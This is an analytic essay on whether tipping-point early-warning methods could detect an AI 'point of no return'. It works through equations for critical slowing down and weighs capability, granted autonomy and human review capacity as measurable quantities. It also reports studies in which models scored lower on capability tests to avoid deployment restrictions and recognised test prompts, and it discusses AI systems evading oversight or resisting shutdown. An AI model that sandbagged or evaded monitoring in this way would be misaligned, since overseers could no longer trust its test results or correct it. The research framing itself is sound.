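# Candidate state variables and control parameters for an AI point of no return

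## What a point of no return is, and what early warning requires

In discussions of AI risk, a point of no return is the time after which a stated set of people, using a stated set of actions, can no longer substantially reduce that risk. Ecologists and climate scientists study related thresholds. Some forests, lakes and ocean currents recover more and more slowly from small shocks before they change abruptly, and researchers have methods for measuring that slowing while the system still looks healthy. Applying those methods to AI would require a measurable control parameter, which drives the system and changes slowly, and a measurable state variable, which responds quickly and tends to return to a balance point after a shock. Candidates for these quantities include the capability of AI systems, the amount of AI output that people can review properly, the share of work that people hand to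 AI, and the similarity of the models in use. Judging these candidates requires a clear account of the point of no return and of what the warning methods assume.

### Whose return, and by what means

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk." He thought people should use this date when judging whether a career plan would produce results in time, rather than the date of takeover in the obvious sense, when AI systems hold political control, give people orders and monopolize violence. The chance to prevent that takeover might disappear years earlier, for example before world output has doubled within a four-year period, or before anyone deploys a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms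 people in all areas.

Kokotajlo gave three scenarios. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match what people intend), and rival groups will have their own version before anyone can convince them of the danger. The conquest may take years, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than safety techniques. They are so profitable that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and little else, and persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no AI project or government will take the risk seriously. He added that the community of people trying to reduce the risk might also have fallen apart.

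Only the confined agent exceeds humans in general ability. In the other two cases, the AI systems are fairly weak, and political will or the public's ability to weigh evidence is gone. Measuring AI capability alone could therefore miss both.

Kokotajlo cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change arrive long after their causes, so the date that matters is the last one on which action still helps. Kokotajlo also conceded that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

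A reader commenting under the post thought that this concession should have been the main point. The commenter gave the example of a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground. Its point of no return can't be determined without knowing what the rescuer has to stop it with. If the rescuer has a net that holds only while the ball's momentum is below 19.6 kilogram-metres per second, the last chance comes after two seconds, because the ball gains 9.8 metres per second in each second of fall. With a net twice as strong, the last chance comes after four seconds. The commenter added that influence over AI is messier than this, and that the world lost some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. If these losses did reduce to a single date, that would be surprising and would need an explanation.

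Kokotajlo replied that his definition had always been relative to a "we". He also measured the loss against the influence that group has now, so influence lost in 1960 does not count, and the point of no return comes when most of the current influence is gone. This leaves open whether the group loses that influence suddenly or gradually, so the critic's demand for an explanation is fair. A tipping point would explain a sudden loss. If some feedback sustains people's influence over AI and fails at a threshold, the point of no return has something close to a date. If influence declines evenly, there is no such date and no reason to expect an early-warning signal.

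In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the definition to governments and their ability to create an international regime that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the limit. He lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose this option and grades each by how hard it would be to undo. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the mere development of a catastrophically dangerous model, since no one can verify that a developer has deleted every copy. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI and losing track of existing chips, and the other four, such as states refusing inspections, as reversible.

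The grades depend on the chosen action. A limit on computation, for example, would become useless if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Better algorithms bring that point closer by reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates Barnett cites. A government that relied on legal liability instead would have different concerns and a different deadline.

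Barnett advises governments to act early because "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return." He writes that nobody knows how much spread of hardware is too much, or how to measure whether an AI system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Tipping-point methods are attractive here because they measure how well something recovers, which doesn't require knowing where the threshold lies. They can't help where nothing recovers, as with the copies of a leaked model, so Barnett's advice to act early still applies there.

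### Soft and hard points, active and passive loss

The AI-risk writer Gabriel Alfour later proposed two points in place of one. The hard point of no return comes when AI systems become powerful enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military, geopolitics or people's romantic lives. Alfour thinks the soft point is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one and likely to come first.

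One reader thought the soft point had clearly passed already. Another asked how it could be a point of no return when political will could be absent now, appear after an AI-driven collapse of the labour market brings a new government to power, and then vanish again. Alfour replied that he had written unclearly, and that he meant an irreversible condition in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains.

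Both of them can be right, because they are describing different situations. Low political will may be a dip that will recover, or it may have lost its ability to recover. A single reading is not enough to distinguish the two, because the difference shows only in what happens after a disturbance. Early-warning theory is an attempt to measure that difference before the ability to recover has gone completely.

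The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which synthesizes evidence for governments, makes a similar division. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it separates an active form from a passive one. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine control by evading oversight, resisting shutdown or frustrating countermeasures. This requires systems that are capable enough, are inclined to use their capabilities harmfully, and are deployed with enough access and permission to do damage. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so broadly, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that their own control weakens even if no system evades it.

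The hard point roughly corresponds to active loss and the soft point to passive loss. Passive loss can make active loss easier, because a society that relies on AI for more and more tasks will tend to grant it the access and permissions that an uncontrolled system would need.

The two forms pose different measurement problems. Passive loss consists of what large numbers of people and organisations do, which someone can in principle count every week. With active loss, the system under study can affect the measurement. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment, and they report that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. A flat series of test results might therefore reflect safety or concealment, and an observer could not tell which from the results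 alone.

### A threshold in one equation

The theory is easiest to learn from the simplest equation that contains a threshold of the right kind:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state variable and m is the control parameter. For example, x could be a forest's tree cover, measured from a convenient zero, and m could be rainfall. The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes.

When m = 1, the speed at x = 1 is 1 − 1 = 0, so x stays put. At x = 1.1 the speed is 1 − 1.21 = −0.21, which brings x back down, and at x = 0.9 it is +0.19, which brings x back up. So x = 1 is a stable balance point. The speed is also zero at x = −1, but that balance point is unstable. From −0.9, x climbs to 1, and from −1.1 it falls and never stops. The unstable point therefore marks how far a shock can push the system before it can no longer recover.

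For any positive m, the stable point is at √m and the unstable point is at −√m. If x equals the stable value plus a small deviation u, the equation becomes du/dt = −2√m·u − u². Because u is small, u² is negligible, and the deviation shrinks at a rate of 2√m, which is the recovery rate. Its inverse is the recovery time, in which a deviation shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size.

Now let m fall, as if the rains were slowly failing.

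| m | Stable state | Recovery rate | Recovery time | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 2.5 |

At m = 0 the stable and unstable points meet and vanish, which is called a fold bifurcation. When m is below zero, the speed is negative at every value of x, so there is no equilibrium and x keeps falling.

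The decline of the recovery rate towards zero near the fold is called critical slowing down. Global Tipping Points (2023), a survey of thresholds in the Earth system, describes it as a general phenomenon in many systems that are slowly forced towards a tipping point. The table also shows its weakness as an early warning, which is that much of the slowing comes late. When m has fallen from 1 to 0.25, three quarters of the way to the threshold, the recovery rate has only halved.

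Resilience, the ability of a state to return after a disturbance, has two common measures: how fast the state returns, and how large a disturbance it survives. In this equation both happen to equal 2√m, the distance from the stable point to the dividing line. At m = 1 or m = 0.25, x recovers from a sudden drop of 0.5. At m = 0.01, the same drop carries x from 0.1 to −0.4, below the dividing line at −0.1, and x does not come back. Random disturbances can therefore tip a system well before m reaches zero. Some systems first jump back and forth between two states for a while, which researchers call flickering.

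### Reading the recovery rate from ordinary fluctuations

The direct way to measure a recovery rate is to disturb the system and time its return, but this is often impossible or unwise. Small shocks constantly disturb most systems anyway, and the resulting fluctuations carry the same information. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard formulas for a system close to equilibrium under weak random noise.

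The first of these concerns variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It equals the variance of the noise divided by twice the recovery rate. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery rate falls tenfold, so the variance rises tenfold even though the shocks are no bigger. Their effects accumulate because each new shock arrives before the effects of earlier ones have faded.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between measurements taken some interval apart. For an interval T and a recovery rate λ, the autocorrelation is e^(−λT). With one unit of time between measurements and a recovery rate of 2, 14 per cent of a deviation survives until the next reading, so each reading is a poor predictor of the next. At a recovery rate of 0.2, 82 per cent survives. This fraction is the lag-one autocorrelation in the table, the correlation of each measurement with the one before.

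Tracking both variance and autocorrelation is useful because either can mislead by itself. Variance doubles when the recovery rate halves, but it also doubles when the noise variance doubles, as it might in a year with more bad weather or bad news. Autocorrelation does not depend on the size of the shocks, but it rises if the shocks start to come in long runs, even with no loss of resilience. A rise in both is better evidence of lost resilience than a rise in only one, though it is not proof.

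Measurements spaced too far apart give no warning until the threshold is very close. With a reading every ten units of time instead of every one, the autocorrelation is practically zero at both m = 1 and m = 0.25, and reaches 0.14 at m = 0.01. An annual survey has this problem with any habit that recovers within weeks.

The number of measurements also matters. The true autocorrelations at m = 1 and m = 0.25 differ by 0.23. With fifty readings at each value, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.19 by the usual large-sample approximation, so an observer could easily miss the change or find one where none exists. With five hundred readings at each value, the standard error falls to about 0.06, and the change is easy to detect. Few statistics about how people use AI include five hundred comparable readings.

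### Why going back costs more than going forward

In the equation above, x falls without limit once the stable state has gone. Real systems usually land somewhere. Clarke and colleagues work with a slightly richer equation, which in the notation used so far is

dx/dt = x − x³/3 − c

Here c is the control parameter, and raising it brings the threshold nearer. At c = 0 there are two stable states, at about x = 1.73 and x = −1.73, with an unstable point at x = 0 between them. If the system starts in the upper state and c increases, the value of x in that state decreases until it reaches 1 at c = 2/3. The upper state then disappears, and the system drops to the lower state, which is now at x = −2.

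Suppose now that people notice the drop and bring c back to 0.6, where the system was in its upper state before the drop. The system stays in the lower state. Even when they bring c back to 0, it sits at −1.73. It jumps back up only when c falls below −2/3, where the lower state disappears. This need to move the control parameter well back past the point of the jump is called hysteresis.

A point of no return can be illustrated with a marble on a tray that has two hollows separated by a ridge. The marble starts in the left hollow. As the tray is gradually tilted to the right, the left hollow grows broader and shallower, and the marble takes longer to settle after each tap. At some angle the left hollow disappears and the marble rolls into the right one. Leveling the tray restores the left hollow, but the marble stays in the right one until the tray is tilted a long way to the left.

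Hysteresis makes return harder, but whether return is impossible depends on how far anyone can move the control parameter. In the first equation, if m slips from 0 to −0.01 while x is at 0, x falls slowly at first, taking about 7.9 units of time to reach −0.1 and about 14.7 to reach −1. A group that can raise m no higher than 0.01 has to act within the first 7.9 units, because by then x has fallen to the dividing line for that value of m. A group that can raise m to 1 has until 14.7. The system has one fold, but the two groups have different points of no return, both later than the fold.

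The weaker group runs out of time when x has moved by only a tenth of a unit, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. This illustrates Kokotajlo's claim, since the outcome is decided for that group before the visible collapse. The example also shows that finding a fold in some quantity related to AI would not be enough to date a point of no return, because the date also depends on who could push the driver back, how far and how soon.

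### How slow is slow enough

Everything so far assumes that the control parameter changes slowly compared with the state. If it changes too fast, the state never gets near its balance point, so its fluctuations are poor evidence of how stable that point is. The balance point also moves before anyone can collect enough readings.

Clarke and colleagues express the condition as a ratio that has to be small, the response time of the system divided by the timescale of the driver. Taking fifty years as the timescale of present-day warming, they estimate the ratio at 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet, 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest, and 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation. These estimates are crude, but hardly any of them is comfortably small, and the Earth system is one of the fields where researchers have applied the methods most.

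The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a driver changes appreciably within a year, a habit that people restore within a month of a shock has a ratio of about 0.08, which is tolerable. An institution that takes five years to rebuild its staff has a ratio of 5, which is worse than the lower estimate for the Amazon. The quantities whose loss would be hardest to repair tend to be slow, so this kind of warning is least likely to work for them.

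Clarke and colleagues examined a partial solution. An observer can compare many similar systems at a single moment instead of following one system for a long time, so the method does not depend on the driver changing slowly. They tested this on a ring of linked points, each with the same fold. The comparison gave reliable warning even under a rapidly changing driver when the links were weak, but it failed when the links were strong, because points that move together are not separate observations. Following one system over time still worked with strong links, as long as the driver was slow. Hospitals, firms or public agencies that use AI might serve as the separate points, provided that they do not all react to the same events in the same way.

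Some transitions occur without recovery slowing first. In *Recovery Rate as Indicator of Regime Shifts*, van Nes and Scheffer note that this is true of what they call global bifurcations, because nothing about the balance point changes beforehand. Recovery can also slow when no fold is approaching. Van Nes and Scheffer list three thresholds that show up in the recovery rate: the fold, the Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state typically gives way to a regular oscillation, and the transcritical bifurcation, where two balance points cross and exchange stability. In the transcritical case, the state can change course without a jump or hysteresis. Slower recovery is therefore a reason to look for a fold, but finding one takes separate evidence about how the system works.

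### Five tests for a candidate

These requirements come down to five questions to put to any quantity that someone proposes as a driver or a state.

1. Can people measure it repeatedly in the same way? The theory needs long runs of readings at regular intervals, with gaps no longer than the recovery time or not much longer. A statistic whose definition changes every year fails, because a change of method can look like a change of resilience. So does a test that AI systems recognise and answer differently from ordinary requests.

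2. If it is a driver, does it change slowly compared with the state? The answer always concerns a pair of quantities. The same driver can be slow enough for a state that recovers in days and far too fast for one that recovers in years.

3. If it is a state, does something pull it back after a shock? Many quantities that matter for AI risk only accumulate. The number of copies of a publicly released model does not drift back towards zero after a burst of downloads. The release may well be a point of no return, and Barnett treats it as close to one, but it has no recovery rate for anyone to measure.

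4. Is there a self-reinforcing loop that could create a second stable state? Kokotajlo's scenario of weak AI spread through the economy suggests one. Money from AI pays for political opposition to limits on AI, and without limits AI earns more money. Such a loop also has to be strong enough. A weak one makes the response to the driver steeper, and it is only beyond a certain strength that the response folds over and leaves two stable states with a gap between them. Showing that a loop exists is therefore easier than showing that it produces a fold.

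5. Would crossing the threshold remove the ability to correct AI? A quantity can pass all the other tests and have no bearing on this. People might abandon one kind of software for another in a sudden and lasting jump, with textbook slowing down beforehand, and governments could be just as able to restrain AI afterwards. Any answer has to name the people and the actions it is about, since a government may still have an option that a company's own safety staff lost long before.

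## AI capability as the slowly changing driver

Most people who worry about an AI threshold picture it as a level of capability, and there are decent reasons to treat capability as the control parameter. It has risen for years without falling back. It also seems to affect the other variables, because people hand more work to more capable systems, which then produce more output to check and mistakes that are harder to spot. Some people now propose limiting capability so that humans stay in control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

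If a jump shows hysteresis, people can undo it only by moving the driver well back, which is very hard to do with capability. A developer can withdraw a model, but its rivals keep theirs, and Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The limits under discussion would slow or freeze capability, not reduce it. In the equation dx/dt = m − x², x keeps falling for as long as m stays below zero, so a group that can raise m again after the fold still has some time to act, but one that can only freeze m has none. If capability were the driver and freezing it were the only available action, the point of no return would come at the fold.

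### Task length, composite indices and an exam that is running out

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by task length. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is, and doesn't mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours or do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

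The level of this measure is rather uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, though neither model had changed. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that is almost five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. It is more sensitive to the choice of tasks, since METR's new set shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023.

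METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. It warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, just as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that range. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Task length mostly measures skill at work that a computer can mark, and skill at other work may lag well behind.

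Single benchmarks saturate faster. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many disciplines, and the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools. If scores follow the S-shaped curve through those two points, they will reach 95 per cent about a year later. From then on, anyone using the exam to measure the driver would see almost no change, even if the models kept improving. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, similarly rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

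A composite index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory note, describes how the index uses item response theory to place every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability on one scale. A model need not take every test, so new benchmarks can be added as old ones saturate, provided that some models have taken both. However, an index point has no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158, but this score doesn't measure how much checking the model's work needs. Theoretical models also use their own scales. One model of skill loss has a threshold at a capability near 0.85, which has no obvious equivalent in hours or index points.

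### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure of capability that doesn't depend on tasks. A language model begins its training by learning to predict the next piece of text. Its pretraining loss is the average of −log p over text it has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

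*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these must be loss values. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not say what the first limit should be.

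Loss is an attractive candidate for a control parameter because it is a continuous number that a developer can compute on the same text for every model, and an agreed limit on it would hold the driver still. But it leaves out capability gained after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During that period, METR's time-horizon estimates rose sixty-fold, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, and nearly all of that gain came after pretraining.

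Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection when he replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

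Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a new training objective or an odd way of splitting up text was a trick or a legitimate choice.

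He still worries that capping pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores did (interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading closed models, which he doubts anyone can assume, the proposed cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap as a start, but they warn that developers would go on discovering better algorithms without using them. Lifting or breaking the cap could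 then release that stored progress all at once, so the driver would appear to change slowly for a while and then jump.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would also track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Only the first is capability in the usual sense. The ability to evade monitoring depends partly on the monitors, so it measures AI relative to the people trying to control it.

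### Ten months is a long time

Capability has to change slowly compared with the state it drives. Anthropic's account of AI building itself puts the doubling time of task length at roughly four months, down from seven. Suppose that some social state, such as the care with which organisations check AI output, takes ten months to recover. In that time, task length grows by a factor of 2^(10/4), or about 5.7. The factor would be about 2.9 using METR's doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, and about 11 using its figure of 89 days for models since 2024.

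A state can't keep up with that. Let its balance point x* rise in proportion to task length, and let the state close a tenth of the remaining distance each month:

dx/dt = (x* − x)/10

With x* doubling every four months, x ends up at about 37 per cent of this balance point and stays at that fraction. The usual statistics would mostly reflect x's steady rise, because any series that climbs steadily has a high variance and a lag-one autocorrelation close to 1, whether or not it has lost resilience.

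An observer could subtract the trend if its shape were known, but would then have too little data. For a system this simple, the standard error of an estimated recovery rate, as a fraction of the rate, is about √(2/n), where n is the number of recovery times in the record. Reducing the error to 20 per cent takes fifty recovery times, or nearly 42 years for a state with a ten-month recovery time. Weekly readings hardly help, because readings taken well within one recovery time largely repeat one another. If capability may double only once during the record, the recovery time has to be about two and a half days. Comparing many organisations at one moment, as Clarke and colleagues did with linked points, would shorten the record needed, but it would not bring a lagging state closer to balance.

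The factor of 5.7 doesn't prove by itself that capability changes too fast to be treated as a slowly changing driver, because task length is only one possible scale. Perhaps society responds to the number of doublings, which rises by 2.5 in ten months. That may not be much if the threshold is thirty doublings away. To judge whether capability changes slowly enough, we need to compare how far the balance point moves in one recovery time with how far the state is from the dividing line beyond which it can't recover. Both distances are unknown for social states, and we can't find them by choosing a scale that makes the driver look slow.

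Speed can also be a cause of failure in its own right. Take dx/dt = m − x² again with m fixed at 1, and let its stable and unstable points both slide upwards at speed r. If y is the position of the state measured from the midpoint between them, then

dy/dt = (1 − r) − y²

This is the original equation with 1 − r in place of m, so the fold comes at r = 1. Above that speed the state falls behind and never catches up, even though a stable point exists at every moment, which mathematicians call rate-induced tipping. The control parameter is now the pace of capability growth, which has changed far more slowly than the level. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before, with the change in pace coming in April 2024. The theory requires a slowly changing control parameter, and a twofold change over a few years is closer to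 that than a 5.7-fold change in ten months. Whether any institution has such a maximum speed of adjustment is still unproven, but it is plausible for a regulator that has to hire staff and pass rules.

### Steps, and a driver that AI helps to push

Users experience capability gains in jumps. By METR's estimates, switching from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 raised the time horizon of the model a person was using from 121 to 214 minutes in a day. Such a release moves the balance point and disturbs the state at the same time. An observer could use these disturbances to measure how long people's habits take to settle after each release. But the next release may arrive before they have settled, and a major release reaches most organisations at once, so the organisations are no longer independent observations.

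People also face different levels of AI capability at the same time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that developers use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. A time series of capability built from public models would therefore describe the driver acting on a hospital but understate the one acting on the developer's own staff.

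A more basic difficulty is that AI may speed up its own development, whereas in the equations so far, something outside the system sets the control parameter. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic, up from low single digits before February 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how this affects the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence for that cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter either, because Anthropic redacted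 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He now thinks that capability adds to labour much more strongly than he had believed. He is less sure that extra labour will keep helping, because researchers need computing power for experiments and a shortage could still limit progress later. Part of the recent speed-up may also have come from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. Human review could slow the loop as well, if engineers can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

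If the state x includes how much research people hand to AI, the rate at which capability c changes depends on x, so c has its own equation, dc/dt = h(x, c). An analysis that holds c fixed to find the fold then describes a system that doesn't exist. How much this matters depends on whose state is under study. Capability is still an outside driver for a hospital, because the hospital's habits have no noticeable effect on the next model, but it is part of the system for an AI developer.

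### The autonomy people actually grant

Capability is what a model can do in tests, and people may let it do much less. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see how much freedom users gave it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

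The fall in interventions may reflect fewer failures rather than a loss of oversight. If success rose from 30 to 60 per cent, failures fell from 70 to 40 per cent, a drop of 43 per cent. The 39 per cent drop in interventions is then close to what we would expect if people stayed equally watchful. If success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, failures fell by only a quarter, and people intervened less often per failure. Anthropic's two figures are consistent with both cases. To distinguish them, we would need to know how many errors people had a chance to catch and how many they caught.

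Granted autonomy does behave more like a slow driver in one respect, because it changes smoothly. Most Claude Code runs last under a minute, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 in early January. Anthropic saw no jumps at model releases, though jumps would be expected if capability alone determined run length. It concluded that people grant less autonomy than the models can handle, and called the difference a deployment overhang. The overhang matters for early warning because autonomy could keep rising for some time after capability stopped improving, so a limit on capability would not hold autonomy constant.

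People can also reduce the autonomy they give AI systems. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and a company that has changed this setting could change it back at any time. Autonomy may be the easiest candidate driver to reverse, at least while staff still know how to review those actions.

It is less certain whether the autonomy users give an AI is a driver. New users let Claude run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. Because this habit responds to experience, it could be a state variable with its own balance point. The same quantity might be a driver for something faster, such as whether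 a user notices an error within a session, and a state variable when capability is the driver.

Breadth of deployment, meaning how many people and fields use AI, is easier to count but changes no more slowly. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, faster than task length was growing. The longest runs became shorter at about the same time, and Anthropic suspects the new users were part of the reason. An average can therefore fall as new users join, even if every individual grants more autonomy over time. The data also come from a single company, whose own model did much of the classifying, and software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions on its public interface. A useful series would follow the same users over time and report each field separately.

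### What units could a capability-control gap have?

Capability matters for a point of no return because it might outrun people's means of control, so perhaps the driver should be the difference between the two. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for AI capabilities that have serious consequences, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. Neither has an agreed measure, so G, the gap between them, is shorthand until someone expresses both in the same units. A widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

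AI capability and human oversight could both be measured in hours of work. Suppose models can complete four-hour tasks and people can reliably check the results of two-hour tasks, and that a year later the figures are eight hours and five. The difference has grown from two hours to three, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.6. Whether the gap is widening therefore depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio, and the definition gives no reason beyond convention to prefer the difference. The length of task people can check also depends on how much effort they will put in, which becomes a larger problem if oversight takes more effort as AI does a wider range of work.

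Measuring capability as a probability avoids having to choose a scale, because zero and one mean the same thing in every laboratory. Testers could measure the share of forbidden actions that get past monitors at a fixed rate of false alarms, which is close to Kaplan's suggestion of tracking how well models evade monitoring. However, this share covers only the actions testers thought to try, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

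The gap could also be measured as the time from when a capability appears to when the first adequate control for it arrives. This lag can be compared directly with recovery times and doubling times. For example, if the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a control that arrives six months late has to work on systems that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as when the capability appeared. But someone has to decide what counts as adequate, and nobody knows the lag until the control arrives.

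Even with better units, G would be a problematic control parameter. C_control includes people's capacity to interrupt AI, and losing that capacity is what the point of no return means. A rise in G would therefore be partly the event it is supposed to cause. It is cleaner to keep capability, or its pace, as the driver and treat the parts of control as possible state variables, each with a recovery time that researchers can try to measure.

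## Human review capacity against the volume of AI output

Review is the best-documented part of human control over AI. Somebody is supposed to check AI output before it takes effect, and many workplaces have records of both the output and the check. The review ratio is the amount of AI output people can examine properly in a given period, divided by the amount produced in that period. People can check everything if the ratio is above 1, but below that, either some output goes unexamined or all of it gets less attention than it needs.

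*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. The review ratio is C/(VL). A team with 400 hours of reviewer time a week and 300 changes that need an hour each has a ratio of 1.33. If reviewer time stays the same but AI doubles the number of changes and each now needs an hour and a half, the ratio falls to 0.44.

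What counts as "properly" checked depends on a judgement about how much checking is enough, so it helps to measure three things separately. Coverage is the share of output that a person looked at. Depth is how closely they examined it. Comprehension is whether anyone understands the work well enough to explain how it behaves and where it would fail. Staff who are told to click "approve" can produce full coverage with little depth, and careful reviewers can read every change without anyone understanding the resulting system.

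### A company that doubled its output

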